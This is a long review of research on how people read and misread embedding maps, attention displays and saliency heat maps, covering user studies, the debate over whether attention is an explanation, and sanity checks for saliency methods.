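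| Task | Mean precision, all twelve methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Find the clusters | 0.69 | UMAP, 0.89 |
| Find the cluster a dot belongs to | 0.67 | UMAP, 0.86 |
| Find the nearest cluster | 0.32 | UMAP, 0.44 |
| Find the densest cluster | 0.29 | t-SNLE, a linear relative of t-SNE, 0.41 |

People could find groups, but even with the best method they were poor at judging which groups were alike. The conditions also favoured the maps. The researchers chose datasets in which at least one method visibly separated the clusters, and twenty other students had picked the best settings for each dataset knowing the number and size of the true groups. The pharmacist has to choose settings for her map without that knowledge.

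At the end, participants ranked the twelve pictures of each dataset by how well they separated the clusters. UMAP came first and t-SNE second. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like PCA, makes a flat map from simple weighted sums, came last. But in the nearest-cluster task, its precision was within half a percentage point of UMAP's, and participants captured more of the correct cluster with it than with any other method.

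*Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (Doh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) studied people's tendency to choose projections that look striking over ones that represent the data faithfully, which it calls "visual interestingness". People can also see different clusters in the same scatterplot, a problem that *CLAMS* (Jeon, Quadri and colleagues, 2024) addresses. *Offsetting Perceptual Bias in Visual Clustering* (Yang, Jeon and Seo, 2024) found that changing a plot's size significantly changed the clusters people saw. A hospital manager who opens the pharmacist's map on a phone may count fewer categories than she did on her monitor.

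Beginners are probably less reliable than these students. Xia and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lewis and colleagues in which experts agreed reasonably well on which projections were good, but novices disagreed widely with one another.

### How researchers use them

Two reviews from 2025 suggest that professionals often read the maps in ways the methods do not support. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) examined 136 visual analytics papers, of which 75 included t-SNE and 31 included UMAP. Researchers regularly used both methods to judge the distances between clusters, the density of clusters or how well two classes separate. 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The pattern persisted after well-known guides explained the problem in 2016 and 2019.

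Interviews with twelve practitioners help explain why. Three had used UMAP partly because they expected reviewers to object to anything else, and two had asked ChatGPT which method to choose. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Eight had adjusted the settings by hand until the map was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated clusters, and four of them did not understand what the settings did. This is the forking-paths problem from exploratory analysis, with the added difficulty that readers of the published map cannot see the rejected versions.

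Jeon and colleagues count any use of t-SNE or UMAP to compare distances as misuse, and recommend PCA and similar methods instead. They cite an experiment by Xia and colleagues, but it does not support them well. People did badly with both UMAP and PCA. They found the nearest cluster with significantly higher precision using UMAP (44% against 39%), but captured more of the correct cluster using PCA. The case for PCA rests on its geometry and on computer benchmarks.

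*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) reviews 71 papers in biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common task, in 46 of the papers, was comparing clusters. Some authors interpreted distances that the method does not preserve. Others labelled the axes of nonlinear maps "UMAP1" and "UMAP2", as if each axis had its own meaning, or ran statistical tests on the flattened coordinates. PCA was the most common method in the sample, and authors often used it to find clusters, although t-SNE and UMAP are better for that task.

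Many papers treated the map itself as proof. In one, physicists measured honey with an "electronic tongue" and took the separation of the dots as confirmation that the instrument could identify which flower the honey came from. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the full measurements instead, since a flat map discards information. The same method suits an auditor who wants to claim that a model represents safe and unsafe advice differently. If a classifier correctly sorts new examples using their activations, then the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of advice, whether or not the map shows two separate clusters.

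### Whether to use them at all

In 2023 the biologists Chari and Pachter argued against using t-SNE and UMAP to explore data. They found that the methods' maps of single-cell data badly distorted distances and often misrepresented neighbours and clusters. To show how arbitrary a flat map can be, they also arranged the cells in the shape of an elephant, and that map did about as well on their measures as t-SNE and UMAP.

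Lause, Berens and Kobak replied in 2024 that those were the wrong measures. They agreed that the maps do not preserve distances. But when they measured whether cells kept their neighbours and whether cell types stayed separate, t-SNE and UMAP did much better than the elephant.

The two sides disagree mainly about what a map is for. If the pharmacist uses hers as an index to find features related to a dosage feature, it has to preserve neighbours reasonably well, but a wrong neighbour wastes only a click. If she puts the map in her report to show that the chatbot keeps medical and legal advice apart, the hospital will treat the gap between the two groups as meaningful. Chari and Pachter's objection holds for that use, and the proof about impostor datasets has since strengthened it. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a technical study sympathetic to the method, also cautions users to check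 insights from UMAP by experiment.

### Interactive remedies

A printed map hides all this, but an interactive one can show some of it. The Embedding Projector, a free browser tool from Google, opens with common words plotted as points in three dimensions. Users can switch between PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, change the perplexity and watch the points move. A beginner who moves a slider and sees three clusters become five quickly learns that the number of clusters depends on the settings.

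The slider has two drawbacks. People can keep adjusting it until they like the result, as the interviewed practitioners did. It also cannot reveal an impostor, because the proof by Bergam and colleagues holds at every perplexity. A pattern that appears at every setting may still exaggerate a difference of 4%.

*t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) presents a tool of the same name, intended to make the choice of settings more systematic. The tool calculates 500 maps of the same data with different settings, sorts them into 25 groups of similar maps and shows one from each group with five quality scores. Users can see how much the maps vary before choosing one, although the final choice is still a matter of taste.

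t-viSNE then displays distortion at each dot. The colour shows how crowded the point's surroundings were in the original data, which the software can recover from the width of the bell curve. The size shows how much of the cost remains at that point. In a set of 699 breast tumours, the malignant ones look more compact on the map, but the colours show that the benign ones are in fact more alike. Large dots flag places where the software failed to reconcile p and q. Small dots are less reassuring than they seem, because the cost hardly registers the distances between far-apart clumps. A badly wrong gap can sit between two groups of small dots.

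In the Embedding Projector, clicking a word also lists the closest words in the original space, some of which may be on the other side of the map. This is the most direct way to check a word's neighbours, but it covers only one word at a time. t-viSNE makes a similar comparison for each point in any group the user selects and averages the scores. For each point, it takes, say, the ten nearest points on the map and the ten nearest in the data, then divides the number on both lists by the number on at least one. If six points are on both lists, the score is 6/14, or 0.43.

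Another remedy is to compare maps. *Emblaze* (2022) presents an interactive tool for this, in which dots move from their positions on one map to their positions on the other. The pharmacist has better reason to take a group of features seriously if it stays together under both PCA and t-SNE than if it appears under t-SNE at two perplexities, because the two methods distort in different ways.

Some tools are designed to explain why a cluster exists. In t-viSNE, users draw a line through a shape on the map and see which of the original measurements rise or fall along it. DimVis, a 2024 tool for UMAP maps, trains a small, readable classifier to distinguish the selected dots from the rest and shows which measurements the classifier used. Both tools are helpful when the measurements have names, such as the thickness of a clump of cells. The numbers in a language model's embedding have no names,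 so a non-specialist would learn only that the group scores high on, for example, number 2,316.

### Tests of the remedies

Chatzimparmpas and colleagues compared t-viSNE with the Embedding Projector. After a video lesson, two groups of fourteen people each used one of the tools on the tumour data to answer questions based on six known pitfalls of t-SNE. Most t-viSNE users answered correctly that the benign group was denser, while most Embedding Projector users gave the opposite answer. All fourteen t-viSNE users agreed on which measurement mattered least to the shape, but Embedding Projector users gave varied answers, and many chose "I do not know". The two groups took about the same time overall. On a questionnaire scored out of 7, t-viSNE averaged 6.2 and the Embedding Projector 4.9, with the largest difference in confidence.

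The density result is the most convincing because it concerns a specific misreading that t-SNE is known to cause and that the colours correct. The other results are weaker because the questions matched problems t-viSNE was built to solve, and some of the expected answers came from its own displays. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot claim the agreed answer about the least important measurement is correct. They also left one of the six pitfalls, clusters that appear in random data, for future work. A lineup that includes decoy maps drawn from scrambled data would address this pitfall directly.

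None of the participants were non-specialists, either. Nineteen were researchers, six were students and three were practitioners, recruited as people who analyse complex data. There is even less evidence for the other remedies. Users of ELIA, an interface that explains analyses of language models, rated its 3D plot very clear, but that does not show whether they read its distances correctly. None of these studies tested live settings, distortion colours, neighbour lists or paired maps on members of the public. Working scientists have not taken up such tools either. In *Unveiling High Dimensional Backstage*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues found 133 papers on making these projections more reliable, but none of the 71 scientific papers that Cashman and colleagues read had used the kind of interactive analysis that visualisation researchers build.

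## Attention displays: what the lines and highlights show

An attention display shows how heavily the model weights one token when it updates another, whereas a map of embeddings shows which tokens or features have similar activations. The attention display looks more familiar because it consists of ordinary words with lines between them or shading behind them. The model's arithmetic doesn't justify treating the darkest word as the reason for the answer, although most people will read it that way.

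### From activations to weights

The standard formula for attention is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

When a layer updates "of", the last token in "The Colosseum is in the city of", it uses each token's activation to calculate three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) explains that the query specifies what information to look for, the key identifies a possible source, and the value is the information that source supplies.

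To score a source, the layer multiplies the query for "of" by the source's key, number by number, and adds up the products. Q and K in the formula are tables of all the queries and keys, and QKᵀ is the table of all the scores. The layer then divides each score by √d, where d is the length of a query or key, because longer queries and keys would otherwise tend to give larger scores. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

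Suppose d is 64, so √d is 8, and consider only three sources. If the scores are 24 for "um" (the end of "Colosseum"), 8 for "city" and 0 for "The", dividing by 8 gives 3, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 84%, 11% and 4%. The layer multiplies each source's value by its weight and adds the results. Attention displays show the weights and usually leave out the values.

Each layer does this several times in parallel, with different queries, keys and values. Each parallel calculation is called a head. BERT-Large, a Google language model from 2018, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so it produces 384 sets of attention weights for every input.

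### Lines, grids and shading

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz, a free tool with three views. The first shows the sentence in two columns, with lines from each token on the left to the tokens on the right that it takes information from. A heavier line means a larger weight, and the colour identifies the head. The second view is a grid of thumbnails, one for each head, which users can click to enlarge. The third shows the individual numbers in the queries and keys used to compute a token's weights.

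In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Vig found an attention head that seemed to match pronouns to the people they referred to. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", this head linked "She" strongly to "nurse", and "He" more to "doctor". Vig suggested that such a display could help developers locate a source of gender bias.

BertViz shows one input at a time, so a pattern may be specific to that sentence. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots all of each head's queries and keys from 200 sentences together, using PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. A query plotted close to a key should give that key a large weight. To bring the queries and keys closer together, the software shifts every key by the same amount. This adds the same number to all of a query's scores, which doesn't change the weights after softmax. The average correlation between distance and score was −0.94 for BERT and −0.79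 for GPT-2, where −1 would be perfect. Flattening the data adds further distortion, which depends on the mapping method the user chose. One researcher interviewed for the paper admired the spirals that some heads produced but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?"

AttentionViz also showed that many heads in GPT-2 give most of their weight to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Users can hide tokens, and the tool rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. This can reveal a pattern, but it can also make the pattern look stronger than it is. If the first token has 95% of the weight and another has 4%, hiding the first raises the other to 80%.

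The simplest display has no lines and shades each word by its attention weight, which suits a program that produces one result for a whole document. Transformer Explainer, a browser-based lesson, also displays attention.

### Why a large weight can have little effect

A token's contribution to the update is its weight multiplied by its value vector. Suppose a comma has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while "lawyer" has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2. The comma contributes 0.09 and "lawyer" contributes 0.2. A display of weights would make the comma nine times as prominent as "lawyer", although it contributes less than half as much.

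For *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the smaller version of BERT and measured the length of each token's contribution in all 144 heads. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gave very large weights to punctuation and to the separator, a marker that software inserts at the end of each passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contributed little because their vectors were short. For the separator, the correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. They suggest that when a head has nothing useful to collect, it puts its weight on the separator so that it adds almost nothing.

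Newer models do something similar with the first token. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it receives a large weight but carries little meaning. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) examined five open models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families and found that the first token's value vector was typically only 5% to 30% as long as others in the same head. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined several models that process both images and text and found that sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length.

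Drawing the length of each contribution instead of its weight would be an improvement, but it would still leave out direction. Two contributions of equal length add up if they point the same way and cancel if they point in opposite directions. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that sinks can point against the meaningful tokens and so shrink a head's output. A short vector may therefore have an effect that neither its weight nor its length shows.

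A contribution can also be large without affecting the answer, because later layers may not use it. And a line drawn to a word leads to the activation at that word's position. By the tenth layer, the activation at "leak" contains information from the words before it, and in BERT from the words after it too, so the line doesn't show which word the information came from.

### What averaging and a single layer hide

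Highlighted text can show only one number per word, so designers have to reduce dozens or hundreds of sets of attention weights to one set. They often do this by averaging the weights from the last layer's heads.

Suppose the housing office's letter sorter has twelve layers of twelve heads, and one head in the last layer has learned the lawyer rule. That head gives "lawyer" a weight of 0.96, and each of the other eleven gives it 0.01. A display that averages the layer's heads shows "lawyer" at 0.09. If a comma gets nothing from the first head and 0.3 from each of the others, its average is 0.28, so the display shades it about three times as darkly as "lawyer".

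A display that uses only the last layer leaves out 132 of the 144 heads. Information often moves in stages. A head in the second layer might copy the fact that a lawyer is involved from "lawyer" to "letter", and a head in the last layer might then collect it from "letter". The display would highlight "letter", so a caseworker would have no reason to suspect a rule about lawyers.

### Is attention an explanation?

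Two 2019 papers with opposing titles disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word. These networks read each text in both directions, then combined the results using a single set of attention weights, so there were no heads or layers to choose between.

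Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a verdict, they should agree with other measures of importance. They deleted each word in turn and recorded how much the output changed. They also calculated gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation of attention was only about 0.3 with deletion and 0.37 with gradients, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Deletion and gradients usually agreed better with each other than with attention. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network was mixing information from different words before the attention weights were applied.

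They also reasoned that different weights should produce a different verdict. They shuffled the weights at random 100 times for each text, and often the output barely changed. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output almost the same. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model was just as confident that the review was negative. There were exceptions, such as hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words revealed the diagnosis and moving the weights off them did change the verdict.

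Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights from outside the model, separately for each text. In a working model, a trained component calculates the weights, and it might never produce the ones that highlight "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

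"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. The first gave every word the same weight and retrained the model. On two sets of news articles, the retrained model did almost as well as the original, so those datasets could not be used to learn anything about attention. The second test trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which made the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace less remarkable.

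Third, they built a simple network that processes each word in isolation and gave it weights from different sources. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
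| Model trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The last row comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the original's outputs while using weights as different as possible. They succeeded, but the second model's weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found by searching separately for each text. The second model's weights were usually poor guides for the simple network, though not for records of anaemia.

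The third test is good evidence that the original weights pick out words useful for the task, but weaker evidence that the original model relied on those words, which is what an auditor needs to know. The fourth test is ambiguous because its weights come from a second model and could accurately describe that model's computation. Still, training can change the highlights without changing the verdicts, which should worry an auditor because a developer might use this to make a model's highlights look harmless.

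The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether explanations have to be plausible or faithful, and that their own results "should provide pause" to anyone treating attention as the one faithful account. Training a second model to find different weights may work only on some tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried this on answering questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the method did not produce different weights.

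### The question in 2025 and 2026

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the debate and conclude that attention displays are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening in the model. Researchers usually replace a head's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and see what changes. To check Vig's example, a researcher would switch off the head that links "She" to "nurse" and see whether GPT-2 still treats the nurse as a woman.

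Such experiments can identify a small group of heads that matter. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave a small language model prompts containing different numbers of two symbols and measured how the counts shifted its preference between two answers. Removing between 1 and 12 heads eliminated 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect, depending on how the symbols were ordered. A null result is harder to interpret, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little and both look unimportant.

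*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) examines the 2019 question in models that generate text. Dangal and Shakya increased the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. If attention to these tokens helps a model use its context, the increase should have improved its predictions. GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model did no better, a larger LLaMA model seemed to do worse, and the effects on a fourth model roughly cancelled out. However, Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for tokens five places apart, while the expected benefit was at distances of 40 to 90, and they ran each LLaMA test only twice. The largest model had about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than current chatbots.

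*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes multiplying attention weights by gradients, so that a heavily weighted token scores low if changing its weight would hardly affect the output.

### Doctors sorting medical articles

None of these experiments shows whether attention displays help people. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighted text on five medical experts from different specialties, who were not specialists in machine learning. Each sorted 200 articles by type of study, such as randomised trials or systematic reviews. For each article, they saw the type predicted by a language model and its probability. The article's summary appeared either as plain text or with attention shown by background shading, the darkness of the letters, or a bar under each word. The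 attention weights were averaged over the heads of the last layer.

After each article, the doctors rated how helpful the highlighted words and the stated probability were on a scale from 1 to 5. The probability averaged above 4 for every type of article. The highlights scored much lower; on systematic reviews, shading averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75. Design textbooks recommend bars because people compare lengths more accurately than shades, but that precision is little use to someone who only wants to spot the important words. Bars also scored worst for effort and frustration. Shading was rated the least mentally demanding, at 37 out of 100 compared with 46 for plain text, although plain text was the least frustrating.

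These are all opinions, and Carvallo and colleagues don't report whether the highlights made the doctors more accurate or better at noticing the model's mistakes. The model made few mistakes, with precision and recall both averaging 0.97, so a doctor could do well by accepting every suggestion. The low ratings may also be due to the averaging rather than to attention itself.

### Judging whether a model is right

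Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, tested whether attention maps help people predict if a model will correctly answer questions about photographs. Participants saw a photograph and a question, made a prediction, and earned a bonus for accuracy. One group also saw an attention map, which highlighted the parts of the photograph that received the most weight. People without maps were right 57.18% of the time, and people with maps were right 56.87% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

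The maps misled people, who assumed that a model focusing on the right part of an image would answer correctly. For example, the model answered "pickup" when asked what kind of truck was in a photograph of a dump truck. The map correctly highlighted the truck but could not show that the model had misidentified it. To see how common this was, Ray and colleagues compared the maps with records of where people had looked to answer the same questions. The average correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so a map's similarity to human attention was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

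The researchers then trained a second program to predict when the model would fail, and used a saliency method to highlight the regions behind each prediction of failure. Two more groups saw these error maps alongside attention maps that the researchers had also changed. Their accuracy rose to 60.00% and 60.13%. The researchers report a 30% improvement in the paper's abstract, but the gain was about three percentage points. Because these groups saw both kinds of map, the effect of the error maps can't be separated from that of the new attention maps.

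| What participants saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Original attention maps | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Error maps and the most helpful single head | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Error maps and attention trained to resemble human gaze | 65.21% | 55.06% |

In the third group, people caught many more of the model's errors but also doubted more of its correct answers. That could be worthwhile in a hospital but not for a casual user.

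The program that predicted failures was right about 70% of the time, so people might have done better if they had seen its prediction instead of a picture derived from it. The doctors also found a single probability more helpful than highlights. A well-calibrated probability may be more useful to an everyday user deciding whether to accept an answer, but it wouldn't help an auditor find out why the model fails.

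### What such small samples can show

Carvallo and colleagues collected 1,000 sets of ratings, but from only five people. If doctors in general were evenly split between shading and bars, all five would still agree with one another one time in sixteen. And if highlights seriously misled one doctor in five, a sample of five would include no such doctor about a third of the time. The study is a good reason to try shading before bars in the next design, but five people are too few to show what most doctors prefer.

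Ray and colleagues had 3,300 ratings without maps and 3,000 with the original maps. If every rating were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.4 points either way. With that margin, the maps could have helped or harmed slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely for this model and this kind of map. The true margin is wider, because several people rated each question and each person may have rated many.

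*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a pilot test of an interface for image generators, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Eight people used the interface to follow how attention to words such as "apple" and "red" changed between steps. Most of them correctly identified four phases in one example, and their ratings were positive. But all eight had backgrounds in machine learning, visualisation or image generation, and there was no comparison group. Their tasks were to read values and patterns off the display, so their success shows that people with that training could read it. The pilot did not test whether members of the public could use the interface to predict or correct a bad picture.

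## Importance heat maps and pictures of what a neuron detects

A saliency map is a heat map that scores each pixel or word by its estimated influence on the output. It can display gradients, the measure of sensitivity that Jain and Wallace compared with attention weights. A saliency map covers everything the model does between input and answer, whereas an attention display covers a single step. The ELIA interface includes a saliency map for text, but most of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort photographs into categories such as "cat" and "train".

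### How software computes the map

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score S for "train". For each pixel x, the simplest saliency map shows how fast S would change if x became slightly brighter. This rate is the gradient, ∂S/∂x. The software computes the gradient for every pixel in a single pass, without altering the pixels one by one, by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers from the score. Some displays use one colour for pixels where brightening would raise the score and another for pixels where it would lower it. Others show only the size of the gradient.

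A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss an important pixel. Suppose the score S rises by 2 per unit of a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 0.5, and then stays flat. At a brightness of 1, the gradient is zero and the map leaves the pixel blank, although turning the pixel black would lower the score by 1.

A refinement called integrated gradients deals with this. The software picks a baseline image b that contains no information, often a black rectangle, and changes it into the photograph in small steps. It calculates the gradient at each step, then combines the results:

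importance = (x − b) × average of ∂S/∂x on the way from b to x

In the example, the gradient is 2 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 1. The pixel's brightness changes by 1 in total, so its importance is 1, which is the full effect of turning it black. All the pixels' importances add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's.

The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, the difference between the input and the baseline, x − b, is zero for every black pixel, so a panther's black fur gets no importance even if the classifier recognises panthers by their colour.

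Integrated gradients also does not show how parts of a photograph work together. Suppose one classifier gives "train" a score of 1 only if it detects both rails and a carriage, and another adds half a point for each. For a photograph with both, the method gives rails and carriage an importance of 0.5 each in either classifier. But if someone covers the rails, the first score falls to 0 and the second only to 0.5. People could not predict this difference from the maps, which are identical. An interface that let them cover the rails and run the classifier again would show it.

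Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero during the backward pass, which gives cleaner pictures than a plain gradient does. Grad-CAM measures sensitivity to one of the network's last layers, where each number covers a patch of the photograph, so it highlights regions rather than individual pixels.

Plain gradients are often noisy, and they can change noticeably when the photograph barely does. To address this, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained a classifier on deliberately disturbed images and smoothed its activations. Participants in a 65-person study rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and more trustworthy. But the maps explain the retrained classifier, whose accuracy on one set of photographs was 66.6%, compared with 96.3% under ordinary training.

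### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer responds to the one before. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when someone replaces those weights with random numbers. They tested this on Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, and on smaller networks. They randomised one block of layers after another, starting with the layer nearest the output, and drew a new map each time.

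Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even after the last block, when nothing the network had learned was left, so they could not have been explaining what it had learned. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a photograph without using any network. An outline of a bird seems a reasonable explanation for the answer "bird" because it shows where the bird is.

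In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, so the network could only memorise which label went with which picture. It did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. The researchers compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that stayed the same after this change could not be describing how scans relate to diagnoses.

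Adebayo and colleagues' result for integrated gradients depended on how they drew the map. The bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of weights, because the formula multiplies the gradient by x − b and the photograph itself shows through. When they ignored the signs of the values, the map's rank correlation with the original also stayed high, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the experiment and also found a correlation near zero after the first step. An interface that colours pixels by magnitude alone would hide this difference from its users.

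### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods failed the sanity checks partly because of the images used. If a handwritten digit is the only thing in an image, even an untrained network will respond mainly to the digit, so the maps for the trained and untrained networks will look alike however good the method is. They made a harder set of images by placing two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these images, highlighting just the espresso in the trained network and both halves in an untrained one.

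Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the randomisation test. A method that produced pure noise would get an excellent score, because two maps of noise never resemble each other. The test can also give an accurate map a worse score for staying the same, because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers barely respond to the surface of a lake, for example, an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after. Binder and colleagues also covered parts of photographs according to each method's ranking and measured how the classifier's scores changed. In that test, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain or integrated gradients, the reverse of the earlier result.

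These critics accept that a map should depend on the model it explains, but their results weaken the case for using the test to rank methods or to reject one for good. An auditor can still run it on the model and task at hand. If the map doesn't change, the auditor needs to find out whether the method or the choice of pictures is responsible. If it does change, the method has met only a minimum requirement, and the auditor still has to cover the highlighted areas and see whether the model's answer changes.

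Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image classifier. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, where automated scores for explanations did not distinguish a trained model from a random one.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

A map that passes such checks may still be little help to the person looking at it. For *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a classifier would report a cat or a horse in each of fourteen photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied twelve similar photographs, half of which the classifier had got right. Some also saw a saliency map beside each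 example, but not beside the photograph they were asked about. Participants earned 50 pence for each correct prediction.

People who saw heat maps were right about 60.7% of the photographs, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't. The difference was statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.045, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The heat maps did not make people more confident.

Across both groups, people predicted 79.4% of the classifier's correct answers. They did worse than a coin toss when the classifier reported an animal that wasn't there (46.9%) or missed one that was (36.7%). They expected the classifier to be right about two times in three, but Alqaraawi and colleagues had chosen photographs on which it was right only six times out of fourteen.

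The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the classifier used. With maps, 84% of these were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% without maps. Contrast and lighting also affect a classifier, but a map can't highlight them because they are properties of the whole photograph. Maps are also poor at explaining why a classifier missed an animal. They highlight the evidence for "cat", so they show very little when the classifier finds hardly any.

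Some of the small gain could have come from people looking harder at photographs with coloured overlays. Testing that requires a fake explanation, and Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) included one in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They showed 796 people bar charts of the inputs, such as the number of bedrooms, that mattered most in two models that predicted the price of Airbnb rentals, and asked which model would be more accurate. People answered correctly 61.6% of the time with charts made using SHAP, a popular method of estimating each input's contribution, and 54.8% of the time with charts of random bars.

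With one version of the data, people who saw random bars were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these people ignored the bars and chose the model with the smaller error on the example, which would have been correct in six cases out of ten. Without the random bars for comparison, a score of about 60% would have looked like evidence that the explanations worked. People who saw SHAP explanations were right 69.5% of the time on the same data, but only 52.6% of the time on the other version, compared with 49.5% for random bars.

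### Sixty-eight studies compared

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps for images. She left out ratings of trust and preference and counted only performance, such as accuracy or speed. In 47 of the studies, some people worked without maps:

| Effect of the maps | Studies reporting it, out of 47 |
|---|---|
| No effect | 33 (70.2%) |
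| Benefit | 26 (55.3%) |
| Cost | 14 (29.8%) |

A study whose results differed between conditions appears in more than one row, and the counts don't reflect how large the effects were. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of performance.

One of the clearest drawbacks of the maps was that people tended to agree with the AI even when it was wrong. If a map highlights a sensible part of the picture, people infer that the answer is sensible too, as they did with the dump truck that a model labeled a pickup. In one study that Müller describes, maps led even medical experts to diagnose disease in normal images.

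Müller's review includes HIVE, a 2022 study by Kim, Meister and colleagues. In one task, participants saw a photograph and four possible classes, each with a heat map and a label such as "class 1", and had to pick the right class. They did better than chance, but Müller points out that only the maps distinguished the options, so this is a weak test. The maps also led people to accept incorrect predictions. According to Müller, HIVE is one of several studies in which maps raised trust without improving the decisions that people and the AI made together.

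Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that even data scientists often misused interpretability tools, including charts of feature importance, and trusted the results too much (reported in Hong, Hullman and Bertini, *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, 2020).

### Where the maps helped

Müller found that the usefulness of saliency maps depended heavily on the task and surprisingly little on the saliency method. When people classified pictures themselves with the AI's help, maps rarely improved their accuracy, and then only when the AI was right. When people judged the AI, maps helped more often, mainly when it was wrong. An auditor therefore has more to gain from the maps than a nurse who must accept or reject a single answer.

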